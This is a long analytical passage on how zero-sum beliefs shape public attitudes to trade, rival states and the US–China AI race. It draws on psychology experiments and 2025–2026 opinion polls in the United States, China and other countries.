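Davidai and Tepper identify three main causes of zero-sum beliefs: threat, scarcity, and too little thought about indirect effects. In one experiment on threat, reassuring Americans that their country was ahead of China made them less likely to see relations between the two countries as zero-sum. If this also holds for AI, news that Chinese models are catching up could strengthen zero-sum beliefs without changing how the benefits of AI are shared.

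Zero-sum beliefs may also lead people to see more threat. Andrews Fearon and colleagues showed 821 Americans short sentences such as "Someone bumps into you", each followed by a word such as "accidental" or "aggressive", and asked whether the two were related. People with a stronger zero-sum mindset were more likely to choose hostile interpretations. The link was modest, accounting for about 6% of the differences between people. It is also only a correlation, so experiences of hostility may instead have led people to see life as zero-sum.

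Even imagined scarcity can produce zero-sum beliefs. In one experiment, students saw the grades a teacher had already given and predicted the next one. When many of the earlier grades were high, they expected a lower one, as if high grades were running out. That prediction would make sense if the teacher could give only a fixed number of high grades, but not if every student could earn one.

Economic conditions seem to have a similar effect. Davidai and Tepper report that people who read gloomy economic forecasts become more likely to hold zero-sum beliefs. Davidai (2023) found in both surveys and experiments that people who perceive a wider gap between rich and poor are more likely to think that one person's success comes at another's expense. But both groups can get richer while the gap grows, so inequality does not by itself mean that the rich took their money from the poor. Similarly,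 two countries can both benefit from AI even if one develops it faster.

The third cause, lack of thought, matters because direct effects are easier to see than indirect ones. If a customer pays a shop £10, the shop visibly has £10 more and the customer £10 less. It takes more effort to notice that the customer preferred the goods to the money. In one experiment, people became less likely to think companies profit at society's expense after considering how profits can help firms make cheaper or better products. People with economics training are also less likely to see trade and immigration as zero-sum, although this may be partly because people who are already less prone to zero-sum thinking are more likely to study economics.

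In negotiations, people are less prone to zero-sum beliefs when they have to explain their views, and when more than two parties take part, because they then have to think about what each party wants. An account of AI that mentions only the United States and China may therefore encourage zero-sum beliefs. Similarly, in Snidal's analysis, relative gains matter more when there are only two states. But thinking harder can also lead people to a zero-sum belief. Someone who studies the use of AI to track submarines, for example, may conclude that this part of the competition really is zero-sum.

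### Tolkin's sport experiment

Thinking about competition may be enough to strengthen zero-sum beliefs, even when nobody feels threatened. Tolkin randomly assigned 1,873 Americans to write at least 20 words about one of five subjects: a memorable sporting victory, a memorable sporting defeat, a happy experience, a sad experience, or what they had done the day before. Everyone also rated six zero-sum statements from 1 to 5. Three were about groups in general, and the others were about wealth, trade and racial discrimination. (Chinoy and colleagues have likewise built an index from several subjects.)

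People who had written about sport scored just over a sixth of a standard deviation higher than the rest. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the average person in the sport groups would outscore about 57% of the others. Mood does not seem to explain the result, because people who wrote about happy or sad experiences scored no differently from those who wrote about an ordinary day. Threat is also an unlikely explanation, because remembering a victory and remembering a defeat both had an effect.

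The effect probably doesn't last long. If it did, people who watch a lot of sport should score higher than people who rarely watch it, and in Tolkin's data they don't.

Calling AI development a "race" could have a similar effect, since a race is a sporting contest with one winner. This is an inference, because the experiment did not test that word or mention AI. A headline about a race with China may also frighten readers, unlike a happy memory of a football match.

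### How inaccurate beliefs survive

Some researchers think zero-sum beliefs evolved because early humans competed for a limited supply of food. Davidai and Tepper doubt this fully explains them. People are less likely to see one side as losing when two people barter goods than when one buys from the other, although barter is closer to how early humans lived. It is also unclear why experience doesn't correct zero-sum beliefs where they are wrong.

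*The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study when accurate beliefs prevail. Pairs of people meet in situations that are zero-sum with probability *q* and positive-sum otherwise. Competitive effort is useful only in zero-sum situations, and cooperative effort only in positive-sum ones. People with a zero-sum bias recognize every zero-sum situation but mistake a positive-sum one for zero-sum with probability *δ*. People with a positive-sum bias make the opposite mistake equally often. Everyone tends to copy those who do better.

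A mistake wastes effort on the wrong activity and forgoes the reward for the right one. Call the total cost *c*. People with a zero-sum bias make a mistake in a share *δ*(1 − *q*) of all situations, and people with a positive-sum bias in a share *δq*. The average advantage of the zero-sum bias is therefore:

*s* = *cδ*(2*q* − 1)

If 30% of situations are zero-sum and *δ* is 20%, people with a zero-sum bias are wrong 14% of the time and people with a positive-sum bias 6%. The advantage *s* is negative, so the zero-sum bias gradually disappears. If 70% of situations were zero-sum, the zero-sum bias would take over. The more accurate outlook takes over as long as people meet at random and care only about their own payoffs.

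An inaccurate outlook can survive if people mostly deal with others who think as they do. People with a positive-sum bias benefit from each other's cooperation, while those with a zero-sum bias waste effort competing against each other. Suppose that half of the population always meets people who share their bias, the other half meets at random, and competing in a zero-sum situation is as beneficial as cooperating in a positive-sum one. The positive-sum bias, though overly hopeful, then wins as long as fewer than 75% of situations are zero-sum.

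Pressure to conform can keep either belief common even when the other has a material advantage. Suppose the positive-sum bias has a material advantage of 0.1 (*s* = −0.1) and the pressure to conform has a strength of 0.2. In the model, the zero-sum bias still takes over if more than 75% of people have it at the start. A society that was once right to see most situations as zero-sum can therefore continue to see them that way after conditions improve.

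Gavrilets and Seabright also add a "cultural authority", such as a politician or a television channel, that converts people to the zero-sum bias. With the same numbers as before, and nobody holding the bias at first, an authority with a persuasive strength of 0.056 would convert 35% of people but no more, while one with a strength of 0.057 would eventually convert everyone. A slight increase in persuasion can have such a large effect because, past a certain point, each new convert makes the belief more attractive to the rest.

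The model contains no data, so it shows what could happen rather than what has happened, and it allows for only two outlooks. Still, it suggests why false beliefs about AI might last. In the model, mistaken beliefs disappear more slowly when they do less harm to the people who hold them. Citizens who are wrong about whether AI competition is zero-sum seldom suffer for it personally, so what their friends and leaders believe may influence them more than the facts do. The same would apply to people who wrongly believed that AI competition was positive-sum.

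### Avoiding zero-sum situations

Many people prefer to avoid zero-sum situations, including people without a strong zero-sum mindset. *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum* (Davidai, White and Gregorich, 2022) reports 13 studies of this tendency. In one, 506 people chose between two lotteries for real money. In the first, each of two players had a separate 50% chance of winning $1 and otherwise lost $1. In the second, one player won $1 and the other lost $1. The researchers varied the participant's chance of winning this zero-sum lottery across groups.

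| Chance of winning the zero-sum lottery | Average result for the participant | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.00 | 20% |
| 60% | +$0.20 | 31% |
| 70% | +$0.40 | 23% |
| 80% | +$0.60 | 43% |
| 90% | +$0.80 | 45% |

The separate lottery was worth nothing on average, but fewer than half of the participants chose the zero-sum lottery even when it was worth 80 cents. Some may have refused out of kindness, since the other player would probably have lost. But kindness isn't the whole explanation, because in another study even people who usually put their own interests first preferred a negotiation in which everyone could gain to one over a fixed budget, though their preference was weaker than that of more generous people.

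Davidai and colleagues attribute people's avoidance of zero-sum situations mainly to fear of conflict. They asked one group to imagine being very worried about conflict at work and another to imagine not being worried at all. Of those who stated a preference, 67% of the first group chose the negotiation in which everyone could gain, compared with 48% of the second. People will accept a zero-sum situation if the reward is high enough. Business students wanted a salary about 14% higher to work for a company that judged employees against each other than for one that judged them against fixed standards.

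Zero-sum beliefs may discourage people from negotiating as well as competing. Among 205 business students, those who scored higher on the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale were more apprehensive about starting negotiations and more likely to think that negotiating causes harmful conflict. A voter who thought the same way about AI might dislike both a race and talks to avoid one.

Countries also have fewer alternatives than the participants in these experiments, who could choose the other lottery. The United States, for example, cannot choose whether China has AI laboratories. Davidai and colleagues suggest that people who expect a zero-sum situation to bring conflict may enter it with pre-emptive hostility. They may also expect more conflict than they should. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (Yang, Liu and Chen, 2025) found, across 12 studies with 2,615 participants, that people overestimate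 how zero-sum other people's beliefs are. If Americans make the same mistake about China's leaders, some of them may support a race even though they think both countries could gain from cooperating.

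## Do zero-sum beliefs predict views on trade, foreigners and rival states?

The closest established evidence for a link between zero-sum beliefs and a wish to race in AI comes from other subjects, mainly immigration and trade. In the largest study, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. Respondents said how far they agreed with four statements:

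- If one ethnic group in the United States gets richer, other groups generally pay for it.
- If people without American citizenship do better economically, citizens generally pay for it.
- If one country makes more money from international trade, the other country generally makes less.
- If one income class gets wealthier, other classes usually pay for it.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. Chinoy and colleagues therefore combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.51. A single common factor accounts for a little over half of the variation in the four answers. The rest reflects views specific to each subject and noise. Respondents were more likely to neither agree nor disagree with the statement on trade than with the others.

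### Links with policy views

People who scored higher on the zero-sum index were more likely to favour redistribution from rich to poor, affirmative action for women and restrictions on immigration. They were also more aware of racism. The next table shows how much each attitude changes when the index rises by one standard deviation. The figures are derived from Chinoy and colleagues' published coefficients, which control for party, income and education.

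| Attitude | Group | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Support for redistribution | Household income under $25,000 | 0.13 |
| Support for redistribution | Household income over $100,000 | 0.19 |
| Concern about sex discrimination, including support for affirmative action | Women | 0.19 |
| Concern about sex discrimination, including support for affirmative action | Men | 0.31 |
| Awareness of racism | White respondents | 0.13 |
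| Opposition to immigration | No recent immigrants in the family | 0.15 |

These effects are moderate. For comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in attachment to the Democratic Party is associated with a 0.50 increase in support for redistribution and a 0.31 decrease in opposition to immigration, though these estimates control for fewer other characteristics.

Part of each link comes from overlap between the questions. Someone who thinks that non-citizens prosper at citizens' expense has almost stated a view on immigration. When Chinoy and colleagues dropped the citizenship statement from the index, the link between the index and opposition to immigration fell by about 60%.

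Self-interest doesn't explain the pattern, because zero-sum beliefs are more strongly linked to support for redistribution among the rich, who would lose money from it, than among the poor. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that people who think one group gains at another's expense want the government to correct the harm, especially if the group that gains is already better off. Immigration is less clear-cut because immigrants may seem poorer, which could be why its link with zero-sum beliefs is the weakest of the four. By the same reasoning, an American who thinks of China as a rich and powerful rival might have more reason to want the government to correct the harm than one who thinks of it as a country still escaping poverty.

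Democrats score somewhat higher than Republicans on the zero-sum index on average, but the two distributions overlap heavily, and the index helps to explain disagreements within each party. Democrats with high scores are more opposed to immigration than other Democrats, and Republicans with high scores support redistribution more than other Republicans. The quarter of Democrats with the highest scores were also unusually likely to say they had voted for Trump in 2016. Chinoy and colleagues think his rhetoric may have appealed to them because it set groups, including China and the United States, against each other. They found no such link among Republicans, most of whom would have voted for him anyway.

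The study doesn't show whether people with zero-sum beliefs want tariffs, because it includes trade only in the zero-sum index, not among the policies. The result closest to a preference for racing is in a footnote, where people with higher scores were more supportive of spending on national defence. They were also more supportive of gun rights and legal abortion, an odd combination that Chinoy and colleagues don't explain. One possible explanation is that some people agree with whatever a survey puts to them, but the main results held when the researchers reworded the zero-sum questions to allow for this.

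### Family history

Chinoy and colleagues also asked respondents about their parents and grandparents. People whose families had risen in relative income were less zero-sum. Each step up a five-step scale, whether in the respondent's generation or an earlier one, went with a score about a tenth of a standard deviation lower. Moving down the scale was not clearly related to the score. Immigrants averaged 0.47 on the index, compared with 0.52 for people whose families had been in the country for more than three generations. Respondents who reported an enslaved ancestor scored about 0.08 higher than others of the same race, age and income.

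Growth in the wider economy shows a similar pattern. In the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, people whose countries' economies grew faster during their first 20 years of life were less likely to think that people can only get rich at others' expense. The difference was small, with an extra five percentage points of annual growth going with a score about 0.02 lower on a 0-to-1 scale of this belief.

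These findings make it less likely that zero-sum beliefs are only a way of justifying opinions about immigration or taxes. If they were, there would be little reason for them to vary with a grandparent's income. But the link to family history doesn't prove that the beliefs cause the policy views. A family's experience of slavery, for example, could lead someone to support affirmative action whether or not it also made them see life as zero-sum.

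### Defending and challenging the status quo

Democrats in the survey were more zero-sum than Republicans about ethnicity, trade and income, but less so about citizenship. In *The politics of zero-sum thinking*, Shai Davidai and Martino Ongis explain such differences by noting that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Defenders of the existing order can therefore argue effectively by pointing out what somebody would lose if it changed, and its critics by pointing out what somebody is already losing.

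Davidai and Ongis tested this by reversing statements. In one of their six studies, some of the 296 American participants read that the easier it is for black students to get into college, the harder it becomes for white students. Others read the same statement with the groups swapped. If places are limited, both statements are true for the same reason. Yet conservatives agreed more than liberals with the first, which describes a challenge to the status quo, and liberals agreed more than conservatives with the second. The researchers found the same reversal when they asked 197 people whether employees' wages come out of employers' profits or the other way round.

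A simpler explanation for these results is that people notice the losses of whichever group they sympathize with. In American domestic politics, liberals favour most of the groups that challenge the status quo, so the studies cannot easily separate the two explanations.

Either way, the findings suggest how people in a leading country might react to a challenger. The United States leads in AI, so Americans who value that position have a motive to see Chinese progress as an American loss. If conservatives defend their country's rank as they defend hierarchies at home, they should be more inclined than liberals to see it that way. The same motive should make people in China notice how American dominance harms them. However, all six studies were about American domestic issues, and liberals who object to inequality between Americans may still want their country to stay ahead of China.

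### A leading power and its challenger

In *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) tested how people react when a rival is catching up. In the winter of 2020–21, 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese people read that their government was considering a trade agreement with another country. Some also saw a forecast, with a graph, in which one country's economy overtook the other's or pulled further ahead by 2030. Everyone then rated the agreement from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

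| Forecast | Average support, Americans | Average support, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| An unnamed partner overtakes one's own country | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| China overtakes the United States | 0.1 | about 0.6 |

In both countries, people were less willing to trade with a partner that was about to overtake their own country. A forecast that their country would pull further ahead made no significant difference.

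Nguyen and colleagues describe the fall from 0.7 to 0.1 as an 86% drop in support, but the percentage is that large only because the scale has zero at its midpoint. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the average would fall from 3.7 to 3.1, a drop of 16%. The averages also leave out the 27% of Americans who answered "don't know".

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the results to concern about unequal gains: people in a declining country fear that trade will help the other side more. The last row of the table doesn't fit this explanation well. The forecast that China would overtake the United States was good news about relative gains for Chinese participants, yet it produced their lowest support. The researchers suspect that naming the United States lowered support because of the tension between the two countries. Naming China may have had a similar effect on Americans. Every American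 who read about a trade agreement with China also read that China would overtake the United States, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall in their support was due to the forecast and how much to the name.

The researchers also asked participants whether their country would gain or lose from the international order over the next ten years. A statistical analysis attributed 97% of the difference between the forecasts of rise and decline to these expectations in the United States, and 63% in China. But people can expect their country to lose without believing that it loses because another country gains. The researchers also didn't randomly vary these expectations, so people who had turned against the agreement for some other reason may then have become gloomier about their country's prospects.

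The forecast of decline lowered support among American Democrats, Republicans and independents. Democrats and Republicans reacted almost equally when the partner was unnamed, but when it was China, Republican support fell by 0.9 points, considerably more than Democratic support. This partly confirms the prediction from Davidai and Ongis's work, but suggests that the parties differ more about China than about decline in general. Support also fell more in places that had imported a lot from China, so some people may have been thinking of local jobs rather than their country's rank.

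### A rival's gain or an unfair split

A person can have several reasons for objecting to a deal that benefits a rival. Suppose an American considers four trade agreements that each create 100 jobs in the United States and differ only in how they affect jobs in the partner country.

| Agreement | US jobs | Partner's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A | +100 | +100 |
| B | +100 | +200 |
| C | +100 | +50 |
| D | +100 | −100 |

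Someone who cares only about American jobs has no preference among the four. Someone who wants an equal split prefers A. Someone who cares about relative gains prefers D, then C, and likes B least. A person with a zero-sum belief about trade may not believe the descriptions of A, B and C, because they think jobs created abroad must be lost elsewhere. They could oppose those agreements to protect American workers, without wishing the other country any harm.

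Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, used choices like these to find out what Americans care about. They first asked people about their general views on trade, including whether they thought one country gains at another's expense. Two or three months later, 2,350 of the same people judged trade policies with randomly varied effects on jobs at home and abroad. The delay made it unlikely that the earlier questions would influence these judgments.

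Most clearly, Americans valued American jobs more than foreign ones. They chose policies that were best for their own country over those with the largest total gain, especially if they thought Americans were more deserving than other people. People can have this preference without being hostile to foreigners or holding zero-sum beliefs. A government that cared only about its own citizens would still sign agreement A.

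Some Americans even preferred policies like D to policies like A. Mutz and Kim attribute this to a perception of strong competition between countries. They had predicted this preference among people who see trade as zero-sum and among people who generally like some groups to dominate others. A wish for fairness can't explain it, since A is the equal split. Concern for American jobs can't explain it either, unless people doubted that both countries would gain.

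Mutz and Kim compare such choices to a folk tale in which God offers a peasant called Vladimir one wish, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much. Vladimir asks to lose an eye. If he values an outcome at his own gain minus *k* times Ivan's gain, as in the earlier example of a deal on AI, the wish is worth −1 + 2*k* to him, so he is better off making it if *k* is above 1/2. Few people would go so far, but Mutz and Kim cite psychological research in which some participants accepted losses for their own group to stay ahead of another.

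Concern about relative gains also depends on the partner country. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of an experiment in Yeung and Quek (2022), *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, such concern is strongest when the partner is China. If both countries benefit, Americans prefer an outcome that puts the United States further ahead. If the United States gains and China loses, they no longer care about widening the gap. This differs from the zero-sum belief that every Chinese loss is an American gain.

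Fairness probably matters too. Nguyen and colleagues cite Brutger and Rathbun (2021), among others, for the finding that people are generally critical of unequal gains from trade. But an American who complains that China gets more could be objecting either to the inequality or to China's advantage. Only cases where the United States gets more can distinguish the two motives, and in Yeung and Quek's experiment Americans preferred that outcome. With China as the partner, therefore, Americans seem to object less to an unfair split than to getting the smaller share.

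People also disagree about what is fair. Some may want equal shares, while others may want each side to receive in proportion to what it contributes. *Fairness according to Whom?* links White and Black Americans' different attitudes to trade to different ideas of fairness. An American who thinks American laboratories did most of the work on AI could reject an equal split with China as unfair without caring about rivalry.

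Some opposition to trade may simply reflect dislike of foreigners. Mutz and Kim describe an experiment about a policy that would help a foreign company. Changing the company's name from British-sounding to African- or Asian-sounding made no difference on average, but it made prejudiced participants more protectionist. A study of attitudes to Chinese AI would need to rule out this explanation, for example by asking the same questions about a British or Japanese competitor.

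### What carries over to AI

Like the question about AI, the trade experiments concern the United States, a China that is catching up with it, and a form of cooperation that could benefit both. News that Chinese models are approaching American ones resembles the forecast that Nguyen and colleagues showed their participants, so it probably affects Americans' willingness to cooperate with China on AI.

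Rejecting a trade agreement costs a country income, whereas rejecting an AI safety agreement may increase the risk of a disaster that harms both countries. Someone who would give up some prosperity to stay ahead of China might not accept that risk. However, AI has more military uses than most traded goods, which gives people a better reason to care about relative gains. These differences work in opposite directions, and experiments on trade can't show which is more important.

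Zero-sum beliefs may also be more accurate about AI than about trade. Mutz and Kim note that economists agree that trade benefits both the United States and its partners, so people who see trade as zero-sum are usually mistaken. An American who sees AI as zero-sum may be right about its use in tracking submarines but wrong about its use in medicine. Economic arguments might therefore be less effective at correcting zero-sum beliefs about AI than about trade.

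In the trade experiments, participants could respond to a rival only by supporting or opposing an agreement. That choice resembles deciding whether to sell China chips or sign a treaty with it, but it has little to do with whether American companies should hurry or follow stricter safety rules. The results are therefore better evidence about views on export controls and agreements than about other aspects of support for an AI race.

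Chinoy and colleagues' results suggest that zero-sum beliefs could make some people want slower AI development. Americans who think that the rich get richer at everyone else's expense may well think that AI companies gain at the expense of the workers they could replace. Such people tend to want the government to help those who lose out, so they might favour both strict rules for American laboratories and a hard line against China.

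## What do people in the United States and elsewhere want from the AI race?

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and most also think the technology is developing too fast. Polls about AI measure what people want more directly than trade experiments do, but the results depend heavily on whether the question mentions safety, China or neither.

### The American lead and the pace of development

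Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. Of these, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. The question didn't mention a rival or anything Americans would have to give up, so the answers don't show how many people would make sacrifices for the lead.

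The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, the month in which Trump and the AI executives disagreed about slowing down. Of those polled, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so the poll can't show what those who rated competing with China highly would give up for it.

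A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 also asked a question that didn't present a trade-off. Most voters wanted the government to write new regulations for AI, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). People who want new rules may expect them to have no downsides, or may not have considered whether there are any.

Gallup surveyed American adults in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. These shares add up to 159%, so if everyone answered both questions, a majority of at least 59% held both views.

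### Naming the cost of caution

Slower development is one possible downside of caution, but it may not seem serious. People who expect the United States to stay ahead anyway can accept a delay without thinking it risks the lead. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters about a more worrying downside on 9 and 10 March 2026. The next table compares its question with Gallup's.

| | Cost of caution: slower development | Cost of caution: China might lead |
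|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2026 |
| The cautious answer | The government should keep rules for AI safety and data security | Letting companies develop AI with limited regulation is the bigger risk |
| The other answer | The government should develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | Imposing strict regulation is the bigger risk, because countries like China might become the world leader |
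| Gave the cautious answer | 80% | 43% |
| Gave the other answer | 9% | 33% |
| Not sure | 11% | 23% |

The first question measures whether people would accept a delay for the sake of safety. The second measures which of two dangers worries them more, which depends partly on how likely they think each one is. Suppose a voter thinks a Chinese lead would be twice as bad as a serious AI accident, but also thinks strict rules would make a Chinese lead 5 percentage points more likely and an accident 20 points less likely. By this voter's estimates, the rules do twice as much good as harm, so the voter gives the cautious answer even though they think a Chinese lead would be the worse outcome.

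The questions also differ in other ways, so these results don't show that mentioning China halves support for caution. Gallup asked about keeping rules, which sounds less drastic than imposing strict ones, and surveyed all adults rather than registered voters.

Other polls that mention China found more support for caution. In the Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, Balara reports that eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. That question didn't state that the United States would lose its lead by developing AI carefully. The Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 mentioned that possibility, and a majority still preferred stricter rules. Swartz adds that even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it.

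Opinion was more divided in a Politico poll in September 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. These answers are consistent if people doubt that slowing down would help. An American slowdown might only delay the disaster if another country would build the dangerous system anyway.

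These polls suggest that support for caution falls when people think about losing the lead, but usually remains higher than support for speed. None of the questions offers a slowdown by both countries with reliable inspections, so the answers don't distinguish zero-sum beliefs from fear of cheating.

#### AI weapons

Americans' views on military AI also depend on what other countries do. In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%.

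Some Americans would therefore support these weapons only in response to a rival. They would hold back if other countries did, as in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A zero-sum belief would not explain their change of mind, since someone who thinks military power is zero-sum has a reason to want the weapons before rivals have them. The question was about "other nations" and didn't name China, so the answers don't show how much Americans' feelings about China affect their support.

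### Who Americans think is ahead

Support for an AI race may depend on whether people think their country is winning, but polls differ on which country Americans think is ahead. In Pew's June survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal, and a third were not sure. In a poll published the same month by the London consultancy Public First, 51% of Americans put the United States ahead and 24% put China ahead, according to *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026).

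The answer options explain only part of this difference. Pew Research Center (2026) offered "about equally advanced" and "not sure" as answers, and about half of respondents chose one of these. But among respondents who picked a country, only 25% picked the United States in Pew's survey, compared with 68% in Public First's. The rest may come from the wording, since Pew asked which country was "more advanced" and Public First asked about capability and innovation. The two organizations may also have reached different kinds of people. Gallup's earlier result is closer to Pew's, with 22% saying the United States was falling behind other countries and 12% saying it was moving ahead.

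About a third of Americans were unsure in both the Pew and Gallup surveys. They probably don't have a firm view about how far ahead the United States should be, and one news story about a Chinese model could change their answers.

### Differences by party and age

Age makes a bigger difference than party to whether Americans want to lead in AI, as Pew's results show.

| Group | Call US leadership in AI extremely or very important |
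|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 26% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% |
| Democrats | 34% |
| Republicans | 54% |
| Women | 36% |
| Men | 50% |

People under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, and voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to prefer careful development in the Fox News poll. Young Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that in Public First's 2025 survey, Americans aged 18 to 24 who expected AI to make society better outnumbered those who expected it to make society worse by 4 percentage points. A year later, the pessimists were ahead by 13 points.

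Pessimism could explain part of the age gap, since people have little reason to want their country to lead in something they expect to do harm. Older Americans may also think of technology as a contest between great powers because they remember the Cold War. A single poll can't show whether today's young people will want their country to lead in AI when they are older.

Democrats and Republicans differ less about safety rules than about whether to prioritize the lead in AI. In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed. The gap was wider in the AP-NORC poll, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In the Napolitan survey, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats called limited regulation the bigger risk, but a gap of that size could be due to chance in a poll of 1,000 people. In the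 Politico poll, Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize the lead.

A belief that the United States has fallen behind does not seem to explain why Republicans want the lead more than Democrats do. In Pew's survey, only 30% of Republicans thought China was ahead, compared with 43% of Democrats. Within each party, however, the people who think China is ahead may still be the keenest to catch up.

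Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to want the United States to develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries (58% versus 30%), according to Vigers and Lall. But only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work independently. The options were about allies, so someone who chose the broad group might still oppose working with China.

### Opinion in other countries

People outside the United States and China mostly watch the AI race rather than take part in it. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries (listed in GZERO Media, 2026), including rich allies of the United States such as Germany and Japan, and poorer countries such as Indonesia and Nigeria. The United States, Japan, India and Vietnam were the only countries where more people put the United States ahead of China than the reverse.

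The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that "a clear majority" put China ahead in each of the other 11 countries. That may be overstated, since Chen reports a share of at least 40% in Canada, Britain and France. If many people had no opinion, China could have been the most common answer without a majority.

Although China was seen as the leader, more respondents distrusted its AI models than trusted them. Public First's net trust scores, the share who trusted a country's models minus the share who distrusted them, were +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China. More than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country. So many people outside the two leading powers may worry more about depending on foreign AI than about which power wins. Just over a third named AI development among their top concerns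 for the next five years, more than named geopolitical rivalries.

Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. People in several countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, trusted China more than the United States to regulate AI responsibly, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). A government that presents the AI race as the free world against China may therefore find less agreement in those countries than it expects.

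People outside the United States also worry about the pace of AI. In early 2026, almost two-thirds of Australians thought AI was moving too fast, according to Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), although the foundation produced the report for a campaign on AI safety.

#### Safety or innovation

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the seven-country study of regulation, is a better guide to what people want because it made them choose between policies. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States compared pairs of schemes for regulating AI. Each scheme was meant to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. The schemes also differed in whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules and whether the rules were national or international.

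Safety mattered most. Across all seven countries, people chose schemes aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than schemes aimed at innovation. This figure understates the preference because both schemes had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. It implies that people chose the safety scheme about 60% of the time when the aims differed. The preference was among the strongest in the United States. It was weaker in China, where it could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.072).

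People in the two leading AI powers were also less inclined to prefer international regulation: Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, while people in the other five countries preferred international ones. The researchers compare this with findings from trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. People may see international rules as a limit on their own laboratories if their country is ahead, and on other countries' laboratories if it is not.

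This explanation is plausible, but there are others. Chinese respondents may trust their own government more than foreign ones, and a large country can enforce its own rules more easily than a small one. Respondents also weren't told which countries would take part in the schemes. An American who favored international regulation might have been thinking of Britain and Japan, and might oppose the same rules in a treaty with China. Similarly, someone who prefers innovation to safety may want better products and not care which country makes them.

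#### Military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. The uses were either lethal or non-lethal, with three levels of automation ranging from advising a human to acting alone. Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. In every country, people were least willing to accept a system that could kill without human control.

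The strongest predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI is beneficial in general, followed by a hawkish outlook, meaning a readiness to use military force. Support for military AI therefore partly reflects optimism about the technology, which people can have without any interest in a rival.

People who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity and think their own army needs the technology because it is dangerous. If so, warnings about AI could make some people want to race. But the study measured these attitudes at only one point in time, and both may come from a belief that AI is powerful.

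Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. This looks like the effect of threat perception (how dangerous people think another country is to their own), although the study did not ask whether people thought Russia's gains were their own country's losses.

### The Chinese public

Surveys in China suggest that many people see the United States as a threat but still want to cooperate with it. In 2025, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 people in mainland China online for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). Respondents rated 17 dangers to China from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

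| Danger to China | Average rating | Rated it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 44% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general AI or superintelligence | 2.86 | 30% |

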